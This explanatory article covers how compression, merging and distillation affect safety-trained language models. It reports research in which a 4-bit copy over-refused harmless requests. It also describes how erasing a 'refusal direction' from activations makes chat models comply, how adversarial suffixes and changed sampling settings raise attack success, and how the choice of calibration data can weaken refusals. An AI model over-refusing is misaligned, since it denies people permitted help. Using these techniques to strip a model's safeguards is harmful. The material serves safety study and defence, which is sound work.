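# How calibration sets, merge recipes and distillation corpora affect the safety of language models

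## What compression, merging and distillation do to a safety-trained model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model to predict very large amounts of text, then adjust them by fine-tuning it on smaller sets of chosen examples and on people's judgements of its replies. Safety training is part of fine-tuning. It teaches the model to decline some requests, such as one for working malware, while still answering ordinary ones.

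People often change a safety-trained model before running it. The model may be too large for a phone or too expensive to serve, or someone may want to combine it with a second model that is better at mathematics. Such changes are called post-training transformations. The common ones are quantization, pruning, merging and distillation. Most of them need some data, called auxiliary data to distinguish it from the model's original training data.

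Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured how common these steps are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights. Among the site's most popular models, quantized models accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025, and merged models for 1.3% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of all recent downloads. The person who picks the data for one of these steps may therefore have had no part in the model's safety training.

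### One aligned model, step by step

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used pruning, distillation and merging, in that order, to make Nemotron Nano 2. The company started with a 12-billion-parameter model that it had already aligned through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It reduced this to 9 billion parameters so that the model could handle long documents on a single graphics card with 22 gigabytes of memory.

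**Pruning** removes the weights, neurons or layers that seem to contribute least. When individual weights are removed, the share removed is called the sparsity. To estimate contribution, most methods run a small set of texts, the calibration set, through the model to produce activations, the values each layer passes to the next. NVIDIA's engineers tried removing each layer in turn, measured how much the model's output scores changed, and dropped the layer whose removal changed them least. They repeated this until 56 of 62 layers remained. They ranked the neurons within layers by summing each neuron's outputs over 1,024 calibration samples. Hundreds of smaller designs fit the memory limit. The engineers briefly trained three of them and kept the one with the highest average on reasoning benchmarks, 63.02 against 62.94 and 59.07. The comparison covered accuracy and speed but not refusals.

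**Distillation** trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The distillation corpus is the set of prompts together with the teacher's outputs, which may be written replies or the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The pruned Nemotron model learned to match these probabilities, with the original 12-billion-parameter model as its teacher. This training used about 136 billion tokens across its stages. Most of the corpus was a mixture of 70% fine-tuning data and 30% pretraining data. The engineers chose that ratio because it gave the best mathematics accuracy in a short trial (58.5, against 57.5 and 57.2 for two other mixtures). The student also went through further rounds of preference training and reinforcement learning. Many people who compress a model only give it a short fine-tuning run to repair the damage, known as recovery training or healing.

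**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training. It works best when the parents descend from the same pretrained model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the weights of such parents stay close together and each hidden unit keeps roughly the same role in both, so their average still produces sensible outputs. Two networks trained from separate random starts arrange their units in unrelated orders, and averaging them usually ruins both. A merge recipe is the choice of parents, method and coefficients, along with any data used to set them. For Nemotron Nano 2, the parents were two checkpoints of the same model, from before and after a last round of training on human preferences. That round had improved the preference scores but lowered some other benchmarks, so the engineers averaged the checkpoints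 with a coefficient of 0.5 and recovered the losses. With that coefficient, each weight kept half of its change from the preference training.

**Quantization** stores weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits. A model usually holds each weight in 16 bits. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that a third party can often make such a copy with a single command, and that most people then check only its capability. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) describes how engineers quantized a vision-language model in the Nemotron family. To make the 8-bit version, they ran 1,024 samples from the training set through the model and set the number scale from the largest activations they saw. They made the 4-bit version by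 quantization-aware distillation, which trains the low-precision model to match the outputs of the full-precision one.

Some transformations need no data. These include rounding weights to the nearest allowed value, deleting the weights closest to zero (magnitude pruning), and averaging models' weights with a coefficient fixed in advance.

### Three uses of auxiliary data

The Nemotron engineers used data in three ways. The 1,024 calibration samples were for statistics-only use, which means running texts through the model and recording the activations, with no gradient training afterward. The engineers used the reasoning benchmarks for selection, scoring several candidates and keeping the best. They used the 136 billion tokens for training, in which gradient descent changes the weights so that the model's output moves closer to a target.

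| Transformation | Usual data | Typical size | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization with calibration | Web text, or a sample of fine-tuning data | 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens in research; 256 to 1,024 samples in NVIDIA's releases | Statistics only |
| Quantization-aware distillation | Text and the outputs of the full-precision model | Varies with the length of the run | Training |
| Pruning | Web text or another calibration set | 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens; 1,024 samples for Nemotron Nano 2 | Statistics only, plus selection where benchmarks decide between candidates |
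| Merging, fixed coefficients | None | None | None |
| Merging, tuned coefficients | A set of questions that scores each candidate merge | The size of that set | Selection |
| Distillation | Prompts and teacher outputs | About 136 billion tokens for Nemotron Nano 2 | Training |

Calibration sets are far smaller than distillation corpora. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, give the customary calibration set as 128 examples of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens, which is roughly 200,000 English words. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) still uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens to decide which layers to remove from a model. Commercial sets have grown. For the 8-bit release described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA calibrated on 256 samples with a context length of 65,536 tokens, for a total of up to 16.8 million tokens, sixty-four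 times the customary amount. The 4-bit model in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) used a set of about the same size. For a newer 4-bit release that also accepts images, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the engineers used 1,024 samples of images paired with text. Even the larger of these sets are far smaller than the distillation corpus for Nemotron Nano 2, which was about half a million times the size of the customary calibration set.

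The classification depends on how a document is used, so the same document can fall under two headings. For all three of these releases, NVIDIA drew the calibration samples from the supervised fine-tuning data, the example conversations used earlier to train the models. Fine-tuning on a conversation pushes the weights towards reproducing its replies. In calibration, the software uses the conversation only to compute summary numbers, such as the largest value that an activation reached, and then rounds or removes weights based on those numbers. A refusal in a calibration set therefore does not train the model to refuse, but it can still affect which weights the method treats as important, in a way that depends on the method's formula.

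### How researchers measure the effect on safety

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. An "attack" may be just the plain request, or it may include an adversarial prompt, such as a string of characters optimised to make refusal less likely.

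In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) sent 100 harmful requests to each model and counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". On plain requests, the attack success rate for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.16 to 0.60 after magnitude pruning at 50%. Checking for phrases takes little compute, but a badly damaged model that prints nonsense will also lack them, so some of the rise may come from broken replies. Kaya instead used a second language model as a judge, with a separate label for incoherent text.

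A third measure is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It is needed because a model can look safer simply by refusing more of everything. Typical test prompts are harmless requests with alarming wording, as *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. In Kaya's experiments, for example, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety training), while its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. But the copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

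The same study found the opposite shift in a different model. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The original Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests and its 4-bit copy for 24.2%, by the judge's count. By human labels, the increase was larger, at about 19 points with a wide margin of error. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test. Compression can thus weaken refusal, strengthen it or leave it roughly unchanged, even at the same number of bits.

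Ordinary quality checks are a poor guide to whether compression has weakened a model's refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B compressed with GPTQ, a method that uses calibration data. Its score for similarity to reference text rose by 8 points. None of the models had more than about 7 billion parameters, and the size of these losses may not carry over to much larger ones. Even so, the results show that a quality benchmark can't replace a refusal test.

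### The refusal direction

Much of the research on compression and safety looks inside the model as well as at its replies. At every layer a language model holds a long list of numbers for each token, its activations, and one can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The refusal direction is a direction in that space that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. Researchers find it by subtraction:

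*refusal direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts*

Chhabra and Khalili used 128 prompts of each kind. They computed a difference at every layer and several token positions, then tested these candidate directions on 32 further prompts of each kind. They kept the direction that best turned refusal off when they removed it from the activations and on when they added it. The number of prompts varies between studies; *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, uses means from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

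*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the two interventions that give us reason to take the direction seriously. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply after the researchers erased the direction from their activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

Researchers can recompute the refusal direction after compression and compare it with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Chhabra and Khalili obtained at least 0.99 for every quantized model and between 0.34 and 0.90 for pruned ones. They concluded that this difference is why quantized models tend to stay safer. Kadadekar's results make that explanation look incomplete, because the similarity stayed above 0.97 in every quantized model in the follow-up, including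 those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya likewise found that movement along the direction did not predict a change in behaviour. So although a large change in the refusal direction is a reason for concern, the absence of one is weak evidence that the model still refuses what it used to.

### The question of scrutiny

Researchers already examine fine-tuning data for its effect on safety, because malicious and even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour, as the literature review in *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) explains. They have mostly judged auxiliary data by its effect on performance. Williams and Aletras report that developers of compression methods usually drew calibration texts at random, believing that the exact choice made little difference. Their own experiments, which measured accuracy, challenged that belief. To improve performance and reproducibility,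 they advised researchers to release their calibration sets, try several, and check the examples for anomalies. NVIDIA's engineers also considered accuracy in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), calibrating on about 1,000 samples of fine-tuning data because it had recovered slightly more accuracy than news articles did.

Someone who compresses, merges or distils a safety-trained model has to choose this data or accept someone else's default. Should they examine its effect on safety as carefully as they would for fine-tuning data?

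## How a calibration set decides which weights are rounded or removed

The answer depends partly on how much power the data has over the finished weights, and that differs between methods. Most of a language model's weights, around 99% by the count that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) give in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, sit in linear layers. A linear layer computes each of its outputs by multiplying every input activation by a weight and adding the products:

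*output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*

In the formulas below, W is a layer's weight matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input. X is the matrix of inputs the layer receives during calibration, with a row for each input and a column for each token. The layer's outputs are WX. The calibration texts can affect the compressed weights only through X.

Magnitude pruning and plain rounding, which need no data, ignore X. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) write plain rounding in *AWQ* as

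*Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹*

where N is the number of bits and Δ is the step between neighbouring values, which a whole group of weights shares. Ignoring the inputs can do great damage. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, removed half the weights of OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Magnitude pruning raised the perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000. Their own method, which uses calibration data, left it at 8.21.

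### Wanda

Sun and colleagues designed Wanda, whose name comes from "weights and activations", around a weakness of magnitude pruning. A small weight on a large input can contribute more to the output than a large weight on a small input. In large language models the difference can be extreme, because a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda therefore scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its input:

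*score of weight ij = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖*

To get the norm ‖Xⱼ‖, the software squares every value of input j, adds the squares over all tokens in the calibration texts, and takes the square root. It then ranks the weights within each row of W, so each weight is compared only with others that feed the same output. At 50% sparsity, it sets the lower-scoring half of every row to zero and leaves the other half unchanged. Then it moves to the next layer, whose inputs now come from the pruned layers before it.

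On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, this gave an average accuracy of 54.2% across seven tasks, compared with 46.9% for magnitude pruning and 60.0% for the original model.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an output has two weights, 0.9 and 0.5, and one must be removed. Their inputs have norms of 1 and 3 on web text, and 4 and 1 on harmful requests.

| Calibration text | Score of the 0.9 weight | Score of the 0.5 weight | Wanda removes |
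|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | the 0.9 weight |
| Harmful requests | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | the 0.5 weight |

Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.5 weight in both cases. If the 0.9 weight carries a signal that the model needs in order to refuse, calibrating on web text deletes that weight.

Now suppose that the calibration set has 128 sequences of equal length and that a share p of them are harmful requests. The squared norms average across the sequences:

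*first input: 1 × (1 − p) + 16 × p = 1 + 15p*

*second input: 9 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 9 − 8p*

It is easier to compare the squares of the scores, which rank the weights in the same order. The squared weights are 0.81 and 0.25, so the 0.9 weight survives when

*0.81 × (1 + 15p) > 0.25 × (9 − 8p)*

*0.81 + 12.15p > 2.25 − 2p*

*p > 1.44 / 14.15 ≈ 0.1018*

In a set of 128 sequences, the threshold is 13.03 harmful requests. With 13, the 0.9 weight has a squared score of 2.044, just below the other weight's 2.047, so it is removed. With 14, the scores are 2.139 and 2.031, so it is kept. About a tenth of the set is enough to reverse the decision here because the harmful requests produce a large activation and the formula squares it. In a real layer, each weight has its own threshold, and for many weights no mixture would change the outcome.

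The equal lengths also matter, because Wanda sums squared activations over tokens and a long text therefore counts for more than a short one. If each harmful request were a tenth as long as a web sequence, with the same activations per token, 68 of the 128 sequences would have to be harmful requests to cause the reversal. Adding short requests and refusals to a set of 2,048-token web pages may thus change the weights far less than one would expect from the number of examples.

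### SparseGPT and GPTQ

Wanda looks at each input separately. SparseGPT also measures how the inputs vary together, and it uses that information to repair some of the damage. It looks for new weights Ŵ, with the required share of zeros, that make the layer's output on the calibration texts as close as possible to the original:

*minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²*

The software first multiplies X by its own transpose to form H = XXᵀ, which researchers call the layer's Hessian. H has an entry for every pair of inputs. The diagonal entries are the squared norms from Wanda's formula. Each of the others is large when two inputs tend to be large on the same tokens. For a weight wₘ, Frantar and Alistarh then use two formulas from the older literature on pruning:

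*error from removing wₘ = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ*

*correction to the other weights = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) × (column m of H⁻¹)*

The first formula determines which weights to remove, and the second adjusts the surviving weights to compensate as much as possible. SparseGPT works through the columns of W from left to right. In each block of 128 columns, it selects the weights whose removal adds the least error, sets them to zero, and corrects only the weights further to the right. Sun and colleagues showed that if every off-diagonal entry of H were zero, the first formula would reduce to the square of Wanda's score. *SpenseGPT* (2026) applies the same two formulas in a pruning method for graphics cards that need two zeros in every four weights.

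How well the correction works depends on the calibration texts. In the two-weight example, suppose the two inputs are correlated on web text, with an off-diagonal entry of 1.5 in H. When SparseGPT removes the 0.9 weight, it raises the other weight by 0.9 × 1.5/9 = 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65. On web text, the removal then adds a squared error of 0.81 × (1 − 1.5²/9) = 0.61, a quarter less than the 0.81 it would add without the correction. If the two inputs are unrelated on harmful requests, the extra 0.15 slightly increases the squared error there, from 12.96 to 12.98.

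GPTQ applies the same idea to quantization. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, minimise the same difference in outputs, but Ŵ now has to consist of allowed values. They fix those values beforehand from the smallest and largest weight in each row, without any text. The data enters when the software rounds a weight w_q and passes the error on to the weights that it has not yet rounded:

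*correction = −((w_q − round(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)*

If the 0.9 weight is rounded to 0.8, the correction from the web-text Hessian above adds 0.1 × 1.5/9 ≈ 0.017 to the 0.5 weight before that weight is rounded. This changes the final model only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two allowed values. But a layer has thousands of columns, and the corrections to each weight accumulate from all the columns before it.

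SparseGPT and GPTQ change the surviving weights, but their use of the data is still statistics-only, because the corrections come from a formula.

### AWQ and the importance matrix

Lin and colleagues developed AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) after testing which weights most need accurate storage. Rounding OPT-6.7B to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then left 1% of the columns of each weight matrix at 16 bits. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the columns with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights.

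Graphics cards handle such a mixture of formats badly, so AWQ reaches a similar result by scaling. It multiplies an important column by a number s above 1 before rounding, and divides the matching input by s. The two operations cancel, except that the rounding error shrinks to about 1/s of its size as long as the step Δ stays the same. The size of the activations sets the scale:

*s = (average |x| for that input)ᵅ, with α between 0 and 1*

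The software tries several values of α and keeps the one for which the rounded layer's output on the calibration texts is closest to the original. AWQ therefore uses the data twice, once to average each input and once to choose α for each layer. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the formula that also divides by the average size of the weights, raised to the power 1 − α.

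Suppose the norms in the two-weight example are average activations, α is 0.5, and the two weights belong to a large group in which neither is the largest. Calibrating on web text gives scales of 1 and 1.73, which reduces the expected rounding error of the 0.5 weight to 58% of its original value. Calibrating on harmful requests gives scales of 2 and 1, which halves the expected rounding error of the 0.9 weight.

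Lin and colleagues argue that AWQ is less likely than GPTQ to overfit the calibration set, because it measures only an average for each input. But AWQ can still damage a model more than GPTQ does. In *Frequency Matters*, Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits, using randomly chosen texts for calibration. The AWQ copy solved 36% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 70% for the GPTQ copy and 78% for the original.

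Many people who run models on their own computers use files in the GGUF format, which they can make with the open-source program llama.cpp. Here the data enters through an importance matrix. According to the documentation of llama.cpp, its importance scores are sums of squared activations. These are again the squared norms from Wanda's formula. In a discussion among the program's developers, EAddario (2025) confirmed that the quantization code uses the scores as weights when it rounds. The page vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization*, which documents a similar feature in another toolkit, gives the formula:

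*error = sum over weights of (mean squared input) × |Q(w) − w|ᵖ*

The software tries several ranges for the allowed values and keeps the one with the smallest weighted error. On web text, an error in the example's 0.5 weight counts nine times as much as an equal error in the 0.9 weight, but on harmful requests an error in the 0.9 weight counts sixteen times as much as an equal error in the 0.5 weight.

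| Method | What it takes from the texts | What that decides | Do the remaining weights change to compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, plain rounding | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Wanda | The norm of each input | Which weights to remove | No |
| SparseGPT | Products of every pair of inputs | Which weights to remove and how to correct the rest | Yes |
| GPTQ | Products of every pair of inputs | How to correct each weight before rounding it | Yes |
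| AWQ | The average size of each input, and the layer's output error | Which columns to round more finely | No |
| Importance matrix | The mean square of each input | Which rounding errors count most | No |

### Why the data can protect a behaviour but not teach one

Each of these methods measures error against the original model. The error, ‖WX − ŴX‖², is zero when the new weights equal the old ones, so no calibration text can give a better-behaved model a lower error than the original.

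Suppose a calibration text shows an assistant refusing a user's request for malware, but the original model would have complied. Fine-tuning on this text would make a refusal more likely. Calibration instead favours the weights that produce the original model's activations as it reads the text, so if the compression goes well, the smaller model also complies. If the original model would have refused, the same text helps to keep the weights that its refusal depends on.

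The number of weights to remove is fixed, so keeping one weight means removing another. Once the calibration set includes 14 harmful requests, pruning keeps the 0.9 weight and removes the 0.5 weight instead, which raises the squared error on web text from 0.81 to 2.25.

A compressed model can refuse more often than the original, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B did. This is a side effect of the damage from compression, not a goal taken from the calibration texts. But the choice of texts can affect which behaviours compression damages. Chhabra and Khalili measured different attack success rates when they calibrated Wanda, a pruning method, on refusals and on ordinary instructions.

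### Why sparsity and bit-width matter

At low sparsity, the choice of calibration texts should make little difference. Many weights are so close to zero that they score near the bottom of their row with any input, and pruning removes these first. At 60% sparsity, the cut-off falls among weights of moderate size, whose ranking depends on the inputs, as in the worked example. Errors also build up, because each layer receives the altered outputs of the layers before it.

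In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, calibrating on either C4, a large collection of web pages, or an equal mixture of general, commonsense, code and mathematics texts. At 30% sparsity, the model kept 93.3% of its original performance with C4 and 97.9% with the mixture. At 60%, it kept 40.0% with C4 and 58.8% with the mixture. With Wanda, another pruning method, the mixture led by less than 4 points at 60% sparsity. The lead was probably larger with SparseGPT because SparseGPT uses the calibration data to rewrite the surviving weights as well as to choose them. The difference between the methods was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, where the mixture led by about 14 points with Wanda and 24 with SparseGPT.

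The effect of the calibration set can't keep growing as more weights are removed, because eventually the model has little accuracy left to preserve. Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat with Wanda, calibrating on each of four collections of pretraining text in turn. The best and worst collections differed by 2 points of average accuracy at 50% sparsity and by 5.5 points at 70%. At 70%, the best of the four pruned models scored only 17%, against 45% for the original, and several task scores had fallen to zero.

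For quantization, the texts should matter less as the number of bits rises. Each extra bit halves the step Δ, which cuts the squared rounding error to about a quarter. Going from 4 bits to 8 cuts it to about 1/256, so there is very little error left for the data to redistribute. Frantar and colleagues' results for OPT-175B follow this pattern between 4 bits and 3:

| Format | Plain rounding | GPTQ |
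|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 bits | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 bits | about 7,300 | 8.68 |

*Perplexity on Wikipedia text; lower is better.*

These figures compare using calibration text with using none, so they are only indirect evidence about how much the choice of text matters. Even the benefit of using any calibration text can be small at 4 bits with newer models and smaller groups of weights. In the tests that vLLM reports for Llama-3.1-8B, plain rounding raised perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96, while GPTQ, AWQ and importance weighting raised it to between 6.85 and 6.92. Calibration data is needed more at very low precision, and llama.cpp prints a warning when someone makes a 1-bit or 2-bit file without an importance matrix, according to the documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

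All of these measurements concern accuracy or perplexity, and Kadadekar's results showed that refusals can fail while quality scores hold up.

### What a low average error can hide

The methods minimise the total error over all the calibration tokens, so a large error on rare inputs can have little effect on the result. Suppose the calibration set in the two-weight example contains 127 web sequences and one harmful request. Removing the 0.9 weight gives a squared error of 0.81 on each web sequence and 12.96 on the harmful request, an average of 0.90. Removing the 0.5 weight gives 2.25 on each web sequence and 0.25 on the harmful request, an average of 2.23. Wanda therefore removes the 0.9 weight, even though this makes the error on the harmful request 52 times as large as removing the 0.5 weight would. If the two inputs are unrelated, the layer loses about 98% of its squared output on that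 request and 26% on web text.

Xu and colleagues found a real case of this when they pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with C4 as the calibration text. The model kept 60.7% of its general ability but only 0.4% of its ability to write code. Average accuracy on commonsense questions barely revealed the problem, since it varied by only 2.85 points across four calibration sets. The share of coding ability that survived was 51.9 points lower with C4 than with the balanced mixture.

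Random sampling makes such gaps more likely. Monaco and colleagues point out that a random sample contains many common words but can miss rare ones. They replaced random texts with texts chosen to cover as many different words as possible. With GPTQ at 4 bits, average accuracy rose by less than one point, but the score on one difficult reasoning test rose from 46.5% to 53.9%. Requests for dangerous help followed by refusals are presumably also rare in web text, so random sampling should be prone to missing them too.

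Even a calibration set that contains requests the model should refuse may not preserve those refusals, because the error formula measures numerical distance in one layer at a time, whereas a refusal often depends on the first few tokens of the reply. A small error can change those tokens if the original model was close to answering, while a much larger error may have no effect if it was not.

### Which texts current tools use

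Researchers usually calibrate the methods above on web text. The original experiments with GPTQ, SparseGPT and Wanda all used 128 sequences from C4. Frantar and colleagues chose generic text to show that GPTQ had not used data from the evaluation tasks. Bandari and colleagues found that the leading pruning methods all used C4. For AWQ, Lin and colleagues used a small sample of pretraining data, and Chhabra and Khalili, following the original procedure, used the Pile, another large pretraining collection.

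The documentation of current tools is less uniform:

- **LLM Compressor**, the compression toolkit of the vLLM project, has moved towards chat data. vLLM advises users to begin with a standard dataset such as ultrachat-200k, a collection of conversations, and to start with 128 to 256 samples. vLLM also lists open-platypus for instruction-following models, and Wikipedia text or C4 for general ones. The user names the dataset in the command, as in a tutorial by Red Hat that sets the number of samples to 512.
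- **llama.cpp** has no default text. The user must supply a file to compute an importance matrix, and the documentation gives wiki.train.raw, a file of Wikipedia articles, as its example. Qwen's instructions for the same program say that the text should preferably represent the domain in which the model will work.

Anyone who follows Qwen's advice for a chat assistant would have reason to include in the calibration set some requests that the assistant should refuse, since users will send it such requests. C4 and Wikipedia contain few exchanges like this.

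Even well-chosen calibration text can be less useful if its formatting is processed incorrectly. Chat models use special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. llama.cpp recognizes these markers in a calibration file only with the option `--parse-special`; otherwise it treats them as ordinary characters. Chhabra and Khalili looked for the refusal direction at the token positions just after the user's instruction, where these markers appear. A file of conversations processed without the option may therefore fail to reproduce the activations that matter most for refusal.

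People who download a finished GGUF file often can't check which calibration text was used. In the Hugging Face discussion *What text do you use to make the imatrix for your uploads?*, an uploader of quantized models replied that the full text was not available to share, but that it included a public file called groups_merged.txt. The uploader added that importance matrices really begin to matter below 4 bits.

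## Choosing calibration data, and what the choice does to refusals

People who compress a model with standard tools can nearly always choose the calibration texts, though they can rarely change the error formula. Few researchers have measured how the choice of texts affects refusals.

| Calibration text | Evidence on refusals |
|---|---|
| Web text | Most safety tests of compressed models use it, which makes its own effect hard to isolate |
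| Instructions or chats without refusals | More harmful answers than with refusals, in two pruned models |
| Harmful requests with refusals | Fewer harmful answers, mainly under attack, in the same two models |
| Reasoning traces | Same broad conclusions as with web text, but no separate safety figures |
| Several languages | No direct comparison; 4-bit copies often lose more safety in Korean and Arabic than in English |
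| Text that the model writes itself | Only in the form of one model's own refusals |

### Refusals compared with ordinary instructions

In the most direct test, Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda to prune Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 50% sparsity. They pruned two copies of each model, using a different calibration set for each copy.

The first set came from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. The researchers held back 100 of these for testing, sent the other 420 to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and kept every request it refused along with the refusal. The second set came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers removed safety-related prompts from it by searching for sensitive phrases.

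They then sent the 100 test requests to each model in four ways. In the plain condition, the model received the request without the markers that normally surround a user's turn. In two others, the attacker changed the sampling settings, once with those markers and once without, and drew five replies per request. In the last, the attacker appended an adversarial string of characters, called a suffix. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

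| Condition | Llama 2: original | Llama 2: refusals | Llama 2: Alpaca | Llama 3: original | Llama 3: refusals | Llama 3: Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 16 | 17 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Changed sampling, with markers | 0.6 | 0 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Changed sampling, no markers | 27 | 26 | 31.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Adversarial suffix | 9 | 13 | 24 | 1 | 4 | 13 |

The calibration set made the most difference under adversarial suffixes. Pruning with Alpaca as the calibration set raised Llama 2's rate by 15 points and Llama 3's by 12. Calibrating on refusals instead reduced those increases by about three quarters, to 4 and 3 points. The two Llama 2 copies had equal rates on plain requests, so someone who tested only those would have missed the calibration set's effect on that model.

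Alpaca consists of instructions and answers, so it resembles an assistant's work more than web pages do, but the increase still occurred. A conversational calibration set may therefore need to contain refusals to protect them, though the experiment had no copy calibrated on web text for comparison.

Calibrating on refusals lowered accuracy only slightly. Before any repair, the Llama 2 copy calibrated on refusals averaged 59.5% on five standard tasks, against 61.2% for the copy calibrated on Alpaca. For Llama 3, the averages were 61.4% and 61.7%. The researchers detected successful attacks by searching for refusal phrases, so they would have counted nonsense as a success. The similar accuracy scores make it less likely that the Alpaca copies seemed less safe only because they produced more nonsense.

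### How firm the gap is

The suffix results come from 100 requests. The researchers computed several suffixes in advance and used the three that worked best, but the main text does not explain how they combined the three results. If each percentage is based on 100 independent replies, Llama 2's gap of 11 points has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, and Llama 3's gap of 9 points has a margin of about 8. Taken alone, each gap only just exceeds what chance could produce.

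The other rows add some support. The refusal-calibrated copy had the lower attack success rate in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. Changed sampling gave 500 replies per copy, but five replies to the same request tend to agree, so they are weaker evidence than five separate tests. The eight comparisons also come from only four pruned models.

A larger concern is that the test requests and the calibration requests both came from AdvBench. Testing on AdvBench may have favored the refusal-calibrated copies because they had been calibrated on very similar wording. Testing with requests from another source, or in another style, would show how far the protection extends. The experiment also compared only a set of all refusals with a set of none, so it doesn't show what share of refusals would be enough in a mixed set.

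Chhabra and Khalili's measurements count against their own view that movement of the refusal direction accounts for the loss of safety. In both models, the copy whose direction had moved further resisted attacks better. For Llama 2, the cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.35 after calibration on refusals and 0.54 after calibration on Alpaca. For Llama 3, the values were 0.73 and 0.90.

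### Web text and mixtures

Before these results, researchers usually thought the source of the calibration text had a modest effect. In a 2024 conference paper, Williams and Aletras compared six sources for quantization and for pruning at up to 50% sparsity. They found differences on individual tasks, but the changes were small when averaged over general benchmarks. Xu and colleagues cite the study as evidence for the earlier view.

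Xu and colleagues showed that such averages can be misleading. In their tests at 60% sparsity, commonsense scores varied by only 2.85 points, while coding scores varied by 51.9 points.

Even an average that covers every ability can mislead, because gains in one area can cancel losses in another. When LLaMA-3.1-8B was pruned with Wanda to 60% sparsity, calibrating on each of four single sources gave overall scores within 0.92 points of each other. But the scores varied by 7.2 points on general tasks, 7.1 on code and 5.7 on mathematics.

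None of the 15 single sources tested preserved all of the model's abilities. With SparseGPT, the best single source overall was MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems. It kept 52.2% of the model's mathematical ability but only 46.2% of its general ability, whereas C4 kept 14.5% of the mathematical ability and 60.7% of the general ability. The equal mixture of four kinds of text kept 58.8% overall, compared with 50.0% for MetaMath. Adding extra code to the mixture raised the share of coding ability kept from 52.3% to 59.8% but lowered the share of mathematical ability kept from 37.8% to 21.8%. Small changes to the proportions moved the overall score by no more than 1.5 points.

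Xu and colleagues did not measure safety and left it for future work. Refusals could degrade as code did, because they are probably also rare in web text. But a working program requires many correct tokens in a row, while a refusal may depend on the first few, so the same error could affect them differently. The 51.9-point gap is a reason to test refusals after changing the calibration set, but it doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

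### Text that the model writes itself

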